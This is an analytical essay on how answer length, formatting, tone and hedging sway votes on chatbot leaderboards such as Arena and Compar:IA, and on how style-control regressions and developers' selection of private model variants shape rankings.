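In a blog post, Liu (2026) analysed about 98,000 battles that Arena collected between 17 April and 25 July 2025. Liu tried to predict the winner of each battle from eleven surface features, such as word count, headings, bold text and bullet points, without using the meaning of the text. The predictions had an AUC of 0.656, which means they ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The features also included a hedging score, but Liu reports no result for it, so the analysis provides no evidence on hedging.

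Liu then compared models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points. Style predicted the winner less well for these pairs (AUC 0.585), but still better than the models' identities did (0.53). An AUC of 0.585 is only modestly better than guessing, so Liu's conclusion that formatting decides the winner between evenly matched models is too strong. The comparison with 0.53 is also less impressive than it looks, because Liu chose pairs with nearly equal win rates, and the models' identities could hardly have predicted the winner.

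The weight of word count in the prediction fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in close matches, while paragraph structure and bullet points became more important. Much of the apparent advantage of length therefore seems to come from matches in which the stronger model also wrote more.

Some of the advantage of long, formatted answers remains after a stricter adjustment. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 127,092 votes from the French site Compar:IA and gave each of 116 models its own score to remove any steady difference in quality between them. They estimated the effects of length, formatting and vocabulary together. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning, enough to turn an even match into a 52% win rate. The same increase in bold text raised the odds by 11%, and more varied vocabulary raised them by 16.8%.

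These features overlap, so their effects are hard to separate. Bold text raised the odds by 27% when measured alone, and by 19% when the analysis also included headings, lists, emojis and code blocks. Lists had no significant effect once the analysis included length and vocabulary.

Voters can see bold text at a glance, but they have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary. In conversations with several turns, bold text was much less strongly associated with winning, while the association for vocabulary hardly changed. That would make sense if bold text mainly sways quick first impressions. But people choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may differ in other ways, and Zilinskas and colleagues don't treat the difference as causal.

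### Changing the length of one model's answers

Researchers can rule out differences between models by changing how much a single model writes. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, using the benchmark's 805 instructions and a GPT-4 Turbo judge. They used one sentence in the prompt to ask a preview version of GPT-4 either to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. The model won 22.9% of the time against its own ordinary answers when concise and 64.3% when detailed. The difference is about 310 points on Arena's scale.

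Dubois and colleagues wanted a score that developers couldn't raise so easily. They fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the model under test and $b$ the reference model. The $\theta$ terms measure their general strength, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference, and $\phi$ is the weight the judge seems to give to length. Because tanh levels off, an extra hundred words counts for less when the gap is already large. The last term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other. After fitting the terms, the researchers set the length term to zero and calculated how often $m$ would have won if both models' answers had been equally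 long.

The concise version of GPT-4 then scored 41.9% and the detailed version 51.6%. Zilinskas and colleagues explain that Arena's style control adapts the same idea to votes.

The length correction created a new way to cheat. Researchers cut most of an older GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that did well and were about as long as the reference answers. The regression attributed the cut answers' poor results to their length, which raised the score from 3.7% uncorrected to 25.9% corrected. Limiting how much the length term could explain reduced the corrected score to 12.2%.

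Removing the effect of length also raised the correlation between the benchmark's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. If length had influenced Arena's voters as much as it influenced the judge, the correction should have lowered the correlation. *From Lists to Emojis* likewise reports that the answers GPT-4 chose were 36% longer than those it rejected, compared with 20% for Arena's voters, although the prompts and models differed. A model tuned against an automated judge therefore probably learns a stronger preference for length than voters have.

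### Long answers with errors and short answers without

The AlpacaEval experiment can't show whether length misleads judges, because a more detailed answer may really be better. Testing that requires long answers that are worse than short ones. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length, the factual errors and the quality of the English, and edited the results by hand. One answer to a question about stress, written with major errors, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

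The researchers collected 5,280 side-by-side comparisons from 377 American crowdworkers. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of the comparisons. GPT-4 also acted as a judge. The ratings below use the Elo formula, so gaps between them mean the same as on Arena.

| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 | 1,482 |
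| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 | 1,096 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1,074 | 1,137 | 1,415 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1,032 | 1,024 | 1,206 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1,025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1,015 | 1,108 | 771 |

Among crowdworkers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while filling a long answer with major errors lowered it by only 66. By the rating formula, the long answer with major errors should beat the short correct one about 58% of the time. Experts penalized major errors more than shortness, by 270 points compared with 133, so the short correct answer should win 69% of the time.

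Wu and Aji report that judges favoured answers with factual errors over short or ungrammatical ones. The crowd did, though it rated answers with major errors only ten points above ungrammatical ones. GPT-4 preferred answers with several minor errors to short ones, and even preferred answers with major errors to ungrammatical ones. The experts rated answers with a single minor error above short ones, which is defensible when the error is an invented name in an otherwise fuller answer, but they rated answers with major errors well below both short and ungrammatical ones.

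The crowdworkers' ratings are close together, partly because they often called a tie, and they agreed with the other judges barely more often than chance. Many probably didn't read carefully. But careless readers should miss errors more than they miss length, which is visible without reading, so these results are roughly what one would expect from hurried voters. The instructions also told crowdworkers to reward level of detail, which presumably strengthened their preference for long answers.

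Wu and Aji then asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy, the crowd rated the 100-word correct answers at 1,056 and the 50-word ones at 963, although neither contained an error. This 93-point gap exceeded the 62-point gap on helpfulness. Long answers with several minor errors scored 1,036, also well above the short correct ones. The experts also rated longer correct answers as more accurate, by 140 points. This is the most direct evidence here that readers treat length as a sign of being right. Some of the effect may come from a good overall impression of the longer answers, because the raters gave all three verdicts on the same form.

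Length can even be a sign that a model doesn't know the answer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions with answers of at most three words and told them to be as brief as possible. GPT-4 went over three words or word fragments in about half of its answers. The wordy answers contained less of the correct answer than the brief ones, and the models were less certain of them on all five sets of questions. Some wordy answers listed several candidates, and others were vague. When asked for the size of a dataset, one model wrote that it was "very large" instead of 3,029. Hard questions may cause both the extra words and the errors, and the result may not extend to answers of ordinary length.

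### The same words with different formatting

Researchers can test the effect of formatting more cleanly because they can remove it without changing the words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues collected 200 answers for each of several formatting patterns, made a copy of each answer without the pattern, and had seven preference models choose between the original and the copy. A preference model predicts or judges which answer people would like better; reward models are one kind. A model unaffected by the pattern would choose the original about 50% of the time.

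| Preference model | Bold | List | Emoji | Opening such as "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 85.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 59.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 28.5% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 21.0% |

The answers in each pair had the same content, so completeness can't explain these preferences. Six of the seven models favoured bold text, but their preferences on emojis and eager openings differed, so the biases seem to depend on how each model was trained. In one example, GPT-4 compared two solutions to a problem about a building's shadow, both of which gave 148.51 metres. It preferred the more rigorous one, but switched to the other when the researchers put parts of it in bold.

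Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing lists from a training set, and a reward model trained on the rest chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same text without it. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the reward model chose the list 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it chose the list 77.5% of the time. The same share of pairs about bold text raised the rate at which it chose bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

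The added pairs were unusually effective training data because the preference always went the same way and the two answers in each pair differed in nothing else. Ordinary votes are much noisier. The researchers didn't test hedges this way, but Zhou and colleagues' count of hedging words suggests that if hedges were consistently penalized, the data would contain far more than 100 examples of it.

### A short caveat against a long mistake

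Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. One model replies, "It probably opened in 1869. I'm about 70% sure, because the canal's other key date, 1859, is easy to confuse with it." The 70% is accurate, since this model gets about seven in ten such dates right.

The other model writes about 90 words under the heading "The opening of the Suez Canal". Its first sentence gives the date, in bold, as 1859. Four bullet points follow, covering Ferdinand de Lesseps, whose company built the canal; the route from Port Said to Suez; the present length of about 193 km; and the voyage around Africa that ships no longer had to make. The bullet points are all true, but the date is wrong, because 1859 is the year digging began and not the year the canal opened.

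| Cue | Short answer | Long answer | What it reveals about the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 19 words | About 90 words | Nothing |
| Layout | One short paragraph | A heading and four bullet points | Nothing |
| Emphasis | None | The date in bold | Which claim matters, but not whether it is right |
| Detail | One other date | Names, places and a distance | Very little, though a voter may recognise some of it as true |
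| Stated confidence | "About 70% sure" | No sign of doubt | How likely the short answer is to be right |

A hurried voter who knows about de Lesseps and the route around Africa may see that the long answer gets them right and trust its date as well. This inference is reasonable, since a writer who gets four facts right is more likely to get the fifth right. But the facts a voter can confirm are the well-known ones, which models rarely get wrong. Only the short answer includes any cue about the chance of error, and the voter counts that cue against it even though it is the correct answer. A voter who took ten seconds to look up the date would pick the short answer.

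The French estimates suggest that a lead of one standard deviation in both length and bold text would raise the long answer's odds of winning by roughly 20%, giving it a 55% win rate in an otherwise even match. In the toy model, 65% of voters who couldn't tell which answer was right chose the flat one. That share would rise to 69% if the advantages of flat wording and presentation multiplied, but most of the flat answer's lead would still come from the assumed dislike of hedging.

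A preference for length could hurt humble models even if voters didn't mind hedges. A model that leaves out claims it can't support will often write less, but one that explains its doubts may write more, so the effect could go either way. If the short answer had the longer one's heading and bullet points above its "about 70% sure", it would be just as honest and would probably win more votes, but readers might then trust the date more than 70% warrants.

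## What style control removes and what it leaves

Style control is Arena's correction for length and formatting. It measures how the two answers in each battle differ in style, estimates how much those differences help an answer win, and removes that effect from the models' scores. Some models move many places in the ranking as a result. But style control can correct only for features that Arena measures, and the published features do not include hedging.

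### How the regression works

The ordinary rating formula predicts the winner of a battle from the gap between two scores. Style control adds a term for each style feature:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln 10}{400}\,(R_A - R_B) + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability, and without the $z$ terms this is the same formula as before. The four features are the length of the answer in tokens (words or word fragments) and its numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. If the two answers have the values $f_A$ and $f_B$ on one feature, then

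$$z = \frac{1}{s}\cdot\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of that fraction over all battles. The computer fits the weights $\gamma$ together with the scores.

Dividing by the sum expresses each difference as a fraction of the total. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, the August 2024 post that introduced the method, points out that 520 tokens against 500 is a trivial difference, while 40 against 20 is a large one. The fractions are 0.02 and 0.33. The formula is cruder for formatting, because one bold phrase against none and forty against none both give a fraction of 1.

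Suppose models A and B meet in 2,000 battles. In 1,000 of them, their answers are equally long, and A wins 540. In the other 1,000, A's answer is twice as long as B's, and A wins 600. When A's answer is twice as long, the difference in length divided by the combined length is one third. If the standard deviation of this fraction is also one third, $z$ is 1 in those battles and 0 in the rest.

Without a length term, A's overall win rate of 57% gives it a lead of 49 points. With the term included, A's score lead reflects its 54% win rate when the answers are equally long, and falls to 28 points. It falls because the ordinary fit credited A with the extra wins that accompanied longer answers. The log-odds of a win (the logarithm of wins divided by losses) are 0.160 at 54% and 0.405 at 60%, A's win rate when it writes twice as much. The difference, 0.245, is the weight on length, and it adds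 43 points on Arena's scale in any battle where A's answer is twice as long.

The example works because A's answers vary in length. If A had always written twice as much as B, the effect of length could not have been separated from A's ability using these battles, and the weight for length would have had to be estimated from battles between other models.

### The August 2024 ranking

LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length, almost the same as in the example. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win 56% of otherwise even battles. The same advantage in lists (weight 0.031), headers (0.024) or bold text (0.019) would raise the win rate by less than one percentage point.

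Voters may still have responded to formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose to 0.111 and the weight on bold text to 0.056. Long answers tend to contain more of both, so the full regression had to divide a shared advantage between length and formatting, and most of it went to length.

The correction changed the ranking noticeably:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
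|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Style control moved GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, from ten places above Claude 3 Opus to one place below it. On hard prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. LMSYS had begun the analysis because users' experience suggested that Claude should rank higher and GPT-4o-mini lower. The adjusted ranking fits that impression better, but the votes were supposed to be a better measure than users' impressions.

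### Tone and emojis

Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each model's side of a conversation into one of five tones, from very negative (angry or sarcastic) to very positive (excited and very cheerful), and added these to the regression with the original features.

| Added feature | Weight |
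|---|---|
| Very positive tone | +0.029 |
| Positive tone | +0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Emojis | −0.004 |

Length still had by far the largest weight, at 0.238. With the new features included, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

The raw win rates look more dramatic than the weights. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. These rates don't control for model or answer length, so some of the advantage probably comes from good models that were also cheerful. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which the researchers attribute to users asking the model to "roast" them.

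Neutral tone was defined as "calm, factual, straightforward", which is how a careful answer to a factual question usually sounds. But none of the five tones indicates how certain an answer is. "It opened in 1859" and "It probably opened in 1869" would both count as neutral, so controlling for tone would not reduce a preference for the first.

### The default since 2025 and the weights elsewhere

Arena has shown the style-controlled text ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The hedging model's 10-point loss in the toy calculation would therefore remain in the ranking most visitors see. Arena still publishes its rankings for text, images, documents and web search both with and without style control. In August 2025 it made the ranking without style control the default for web search, after noticing that style affected those votes differently.

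RSI Arena tested whether AI agents can train chat models on their own. Ten agents each trained a model from the same starting point, and people compared the results in blind battles modelled on Arena's. The agents then received the votes on their models and had three more days to improve the models before a second round of voting. Huang and colleagues fitted the four style weights separately for each round.

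| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Arena with tone, 2025 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The RSI Arena weights come from only 795 and 1,096 votes. The 95% interval for the length weight runs from about −0.04 to 0.37 in round 1 and from 0.24 to 0.56 in round 2. Both intervals include Arena's value, and the apparent rise between rounds may be noise. The weight for lists, however, was clearly above Arena's in both rounds, even allowing for sampling error. The size of a style effect seems to depend on the voters, the prompts and the models, so weights from one leaderboard can't simply be applied to another.

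In round 1, style control narrowed the spread of the ten models' scores from 365 points to 208. It also removed the lead that NVIDIA's own version of the model, which served as a reference, had over the best agent-trained model. Their scores went from 1,182 and 1,161 to 1,094 and 1,095.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar regression but reports raw win rates instead of the weights. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%; the rest were presumably ties. The regression uses the plain difference in tokens, so 100 extra tokens count the same in a short answer as in a long one. Scale AI's November 2025 *SEAL Showdown* update ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long answers, joint first without style control and 12th with it.

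Scale AI also controls for loading time. Its users favoured slower answers, and the company suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of deeper thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering from second place to seventh. Users may favour some slow answers only because they seem more thorough, but a model that spends longer on a problem may also solve it better, and the regression does not distinguish between the two.

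### The French ranking before and after correction

The fullest test of style control comes from the French Compar:IA study. Zilinskas and colleagues started from 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, from a July 2026 release, and reconstructed what each voter could see when voting. They then compared an uncorrected ranking of 116 models with one corrected for formatting only and one corrected for formatting, length and language. The full correction uses the 127,092 votes for which they had every measurement.

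Their measure of vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50, averaged over the answer. Unlike a plain count of different words, it hardly changes with the answer's length. One standard deviation more variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning, equivalent to 27 points on Arena's scale. Bold text was associated with 11% higher odds, or 18 points. Excluding capitalised words, to remove most names, reduced the effect of variety to 13.3%, but it may still reflect specific subject matter as well as good prose.

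Without a separate score for each model, the estimates were much higher, at 32.3% for vocabulary variety and 29.1% for bold text. Models with high win rates also tend to use a more varied vocabulary and more bold text, so a correction that ignored which model wrote each answer would have attributed the higher estimates entirely to style.

The full correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and Mistral Large fell 33. GPT-5.3 rose 43 places, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose 28. In late July 2026, Compar:IA's live site, which corrects for length and formatting by default, ranked GPT-5.3 first with the correction and 47th without it.

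A ranking with GPT-5.3 at the top looks more believable to anyone who expects that model to lead. Zilinskas and colleagues count this as useful evidence but not as independent validation, because the expectation comes from prior beliefs and other evaluations. If style control removes a bias and leaves ability, the corrected rankings should agree better with tests that don't involve votes. The researchers compared all three rankings with seven such tests using rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

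| Test | Models | No correction | Formatting only | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (broad ability) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
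| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The ranking corrected for formatting agreed slightly less well with all seven tests than the uncorrected ranking did. The fully corrected ranking agreed less well with six and better with one. None of these differences was statistically clear, and the tests share many of the same models, so the seven results aren't independent. Still, there is no sign of the hoped-for improvement in agreement.

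The comparison is weaker than its size suggests because it leaves out some of the models that moved most, including GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which are missing from the match with the Epoch index. The tests may also measure different qualities from those that make a good chat answer, since a model can solve hard mathematics problems but explain them badly.

When the researchers compared the three rankings with Arena's, the one corrected for formatting agreed slightly better than the uncorrected one, even with Arena's own uncorrected ranking, but these differences were not clear either. In round 1 of RSI Arena, which is much smaller, style control also made little difference. Its models' progress on benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73 with their ratings before style control and 0.72 after it.

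### When the correction removes substance

In the worked example, A may have won more often when it wrote more because voters liked length itself or because its longer answers were more complete. In both cases the weight on length is 0.245, and style control takes the same 21 points off A's lead. If voters were rewarding better answers, style control removed points that A had earned.

When LMSYS introduced style control, it acknowledged that holding length fixed can remove some of the effect of ability along with any bias. Its example is a reasoning question where writing out the steps makes the answer both longer and more likely to be right. Style control then treats some of the votes the answer won by being right as an effect of its length.

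Some of the reward for length in the French data may be a reward for completeness. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. One would expect this if a second paragraph often supplies something the user needed and a tenth rarely does. A single length weight for all answers will therefore be wrong for many of them. Arena's proportional formula partly addresses this by counting a hundred extra tokens less in a long answer than in a short one.

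The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, as one of the RSI Arena models shows. In round 1, the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote answers with a median length of 61 tokens and finished last, 207 style-controlled points behind the NVIDIA reference. By round 2 its median was 508 tokens and it trailed by only 35 style-controlled points. If the model had only become wordier, and style control had worked perfectly, its style-controlled rating should hardly have changed. Its benchmark results improved only slightly, so it probably had not become much more capable. Perhaps its early answers were so short that they left out things people wanted, or perhaps style control corrects too little when the difference in length is extreme.

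The corrected score also predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting, which is not what most people want to learn from a leaderboard. In a short extra round of voting, the NVIDIA model won 39 battles against the best agent-trained model and lost 18, although their corrected ratings were level. (Some of these battles used web search, and the ratings exclude such battles.) Someone choosing between the two models would get answers with their original length and formatting, and voters clearly preferred NVIDIA's. The corrected score may be the better guide to which model is more capable, but only as far as style and substance can be separated.

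An experiment could separate them by showing some voters an answer with headings and bold text and others the same answer without that formatting, then comparing the votes. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending such an experiment in September 2026. Until someone runs it, they advise leaderboards to publish both rankings and to describe the correction as a choice. The gap between a model's two positions then shows how much its rank depends on presentation, and neither is treated as the true one.

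### Adding hedges to the formula

Style control restores some of the votes a model loses when its answers are shorter because they leave out claims it can't support, but it doesn't help a model that expresses uncertainty in its answers.

Arena could add hedging as a fifth feature. LMSYS suggested in 2024 that the regression could include words associated with refusal, and Arena has since added terms for position and same-company bias. A hedging feature could be 1 if only A hedged, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The regression would then estimate the average number of votes lost to a hedge and remove that effect from the scores.

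To show what this would achieve, the toy model compares three versions of one chat model that give the same answers and differ only in where they hedge. The answers have a 50% chance of being right on a fifth of the prompts and a 95% chance on the rest. One version never hedges. The careful version hedges only on the fifth where its answers are less reliable. The misguided version hedges just as often, but only on prompts where its answers have a 95% chance of being right. Both hedging versions play many battles against the version that never hedges, and the table gives their scores relative to it.

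| Version | No voter can tell: before | No voter can tell: after | 30% can tell: before | 30% can tell: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | −21 | 0 | −10 | +6 |
| Misguided | −21 | 0 | −22 | −6 |

If no voter can tell whether an answer is right, the correction stops hedging from lowering a model's score. But the careful and misguided versions then get the same score. So would a version that put "probably" in every answer, which would have lost 108 points without the correction. Developers would no longer have a reason to remove hedges, but the correction wouldn't encourage them to put hedges in the right places.

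If 30% of voters can tell which answers are wrong, the careful version comes out ahead, but the correction is not the reason. It adds about 16 points to both hedging versions, so the gap between them still comes entirely from the voters who noticed the wrong answers. The careful version passes the one that never hedges only because its hedges lose it fewer points than the average hedge, while the correction restores the average loss. A different mix of hedges on the site would change that average, and the careful version would get a different bonus for the same behaviour.

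Real votes would make the estimate worse. In the toy model both sides give the same answer, but two real models often disagree. A well-calibrated model hedges when it is likely to be wrong, so it would lose many of those battles even if voters had nothing against hedges. The regression would attribute some of the losses caused by errors to the hedge, so the correction may give the model points it didn't earn. Controlling for length may do the opposite and take away points that a model earned.

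Developers could exploit the feature too. The correction would credit every hedge equally, so a model could gain by using hedges that the software counts but voters barely notice, such as a passing "I think" in the last sentence. Researchers inflated a length-controlled AlpacaEval score with truncated answers by exploiting the same kind of gap between what a formula measures and what it is supposed to correct.

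The estimate would still be useful because it would show whether hedging is associated with losing votes on Arena, which nobody has established. Comparing scores with and without the feature would also show which models it affects. Arena could publish the estimate as a diagnostic without using it to rank models.

### Why crediting calibration needs an answer key

A feature computed only from an answer's wording can't distinguish a warranted hedge from an unwarranted one. It has the same value for the hedged Suez answer whether the model gets 70% or 99% of such dates right. A language model that grades how sure each answer sounds would measure stated confidence more precisely, but it still wouldn't measure how often the answering model is right.

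Style control would need a feature that measures the gap between how sure an answer sounds and how likely the model is to be right on that kind of question. Estimating that likelihood requires checking many of the model's answers against the facts. An analyst could separate hedges on right answers from hedges on wrong ones to see whether voters treat them differently, but scoring models this way would be unfair, because well-calibrated answers marked "70% sure" are right seven times out of ten.

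Style control would also be the wrong way to use a measure of calibration. A control estimates how much voters reward a feature and then removes that reward from the score. If a few informed voters were giving calibrated models extra votes, controlling for calibration would remove the advantage those votes gave. To give credit for calibration, Arena would have to add it to the score with a weight it chose itself, because the right weight can't be estimated from the votes of people who can't check the answers.

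Arena already does something similar for accuracy. Its factuality ranking, which users have to switch on, dates from 14 July 2026 (*Product Changelog*, 2026). The ranking is a weighted combination of voters' preferences and the correctness of the claims in each answer (*How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, 2026). A claim counts as factual if credible online sources show it to be true. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' factuality and preference scores, so checking the claims adds information that the votes mostly lack.

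That definition ignores stated confidence. A claim that the canal opened in 1859 is scored on whether the date is right, regardless of how sure the model sounded. An answer that avoids saying anything informative also gets a perfect score. Arena acknowledges this and notes that such answers do badly with voters, which is one reason to combine the two measures. But a model that hedged a false claim would get little or no credit for the hedge unless the voter gave it.

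Arena already checks individual claims, though, which is most of the effort. It could also record whether the answer hedged each claim, then compare how often a model's hedged and unhedged claims are true. If 99% of the unhedged claims were true and 70% of the hedged ones, readers could treat the model's hedges as a sign that a claim was less reliable. If both figures were 99%, the hedges wouldn't help readers judge which claims to trust. With 200 hedged claims from one model, the margin of error on a figure of 70% would be about 6 percentage points, or somewhat more if errors cluster within answers, which is easily small enough to distinguish the two cases. The method would cover only prompts with checkable facts, not requests for advice, opinion or fiction.

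## How developers' choices turn a voting bias into a model trait

A preference among voters changes a chat model only if the developer acts on it. A developer can test several versions of a model on Arena and release the one that scores best, or can train the model on the votes. Training can push the model's behaviour well outside the range of the finished versions a developer could otherwise choose from.

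### Choosing the best of 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. In the first three months of 2025, it found 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard, another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for questions about images, and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

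A developer could see each variant's score in private, publish the best one and withdraw the rest. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 lies about 2 standard deviations above their average. Any trait that tends to accompany a high score rises as well, by an expected

$$\Delta = \rho \times m_N \times s$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the trait and the score across variants, $m_N$ is how many standard deviations the best of $N$ variants lies above the average, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the trait. With a correlation of 0.3, choosing the best of 27 variants moves the trait by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations. The 0.3 is illustrative, because developers don't publish the scores of their unreleased variants.

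Suppose the variants hedge on 20% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and those that hedge less tend to score higher.

| Variants tested | Best score (standard deviations above average) | Shift in hedging (standard deviations) | Chosen variant hedges on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.25 | 18.7% of prompts |
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.46 | 17.7% |
| 27 | 2.00 | −0.60 | 17.0% |
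| 50 | 2.25 | −0.67 | 16.6% |

Singh and colleagues recommend limiting private testing, for example to three variants at a time. Reducing the number of variants from 27 to three would cut the loss of hedging by more than half. If a developer built each new model on the last chosen variant and selected again, hedging could fall another 3 points each time, provided the new variants differed as much as the old ones.

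A correlation of 0.3 is probably too high for hedging alone. In the toy calculation, a model that hedged on a fifth of prompts lost about 10 rating points, so a difference of 5 percentage points in hedging would change the rating by about 2.6 points. If the variants' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation would be only 0.13, and the highest-scoring of 27 variants would hedge on 18.7% of prompts instead of 17%. The correlation could be higher if hedging tends to occur with something voters dislike more, such as short or unenthusiastic answers. Selection would then remove hedges even if no voter minded them.

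### Arena's reply

Singh and colleagues simulated how much a developer gains by publishing only the best score. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one part of the paper and about 50 points from twenty in another. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, those gains imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, so the gain depends mainly on how much the simulated variants differ.

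"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a test of submitting multiple variants to the live site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread, and that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also denied that the testing was secret or reserved for favoured companies. It wrote that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit variants while there was capacity. It estimated that private testing adds around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the gain fades to zero as new votes arrive.

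Eleven points is about what luck would produce. If 50 identical variants each received 3,000 votes, each score would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest variant would score about 14 points too high, or a little less after accounting for ties. New votes do remove this kind of error.

More votes don't remove a real difference in what voters like. Arena argues that any larger gain must come from "substantial model improvements" and that helping developers find their best model is good, but votes are the only measure of improvement here. If voters prefer unhedged answers, a variant that drops its warranted hedges counts as improved, and it will keep its higher score however many people vote. More votes also strengthen this selection, because developers then choose variants less by luck and more by the traits voters respond to.

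Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently. In its reply, Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Under its later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of any model tested by a developer before release as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. Developers can still test several private variants, with no stated maximum, and withdraw them.

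People can also distort the ranking on purpose. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) showed in a simulation that an attacker could identify models by their answers and move them up or down with dishonest votes. The researchers also worked with Arena on defences. Dishonest votes help whichever model the attacker favours, so they don't select for a style.

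### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. The version on Arena was a different one, named Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. It ranked second, and according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, fifth with style control. (Arena's later control for tone and emojis lowered it too.)

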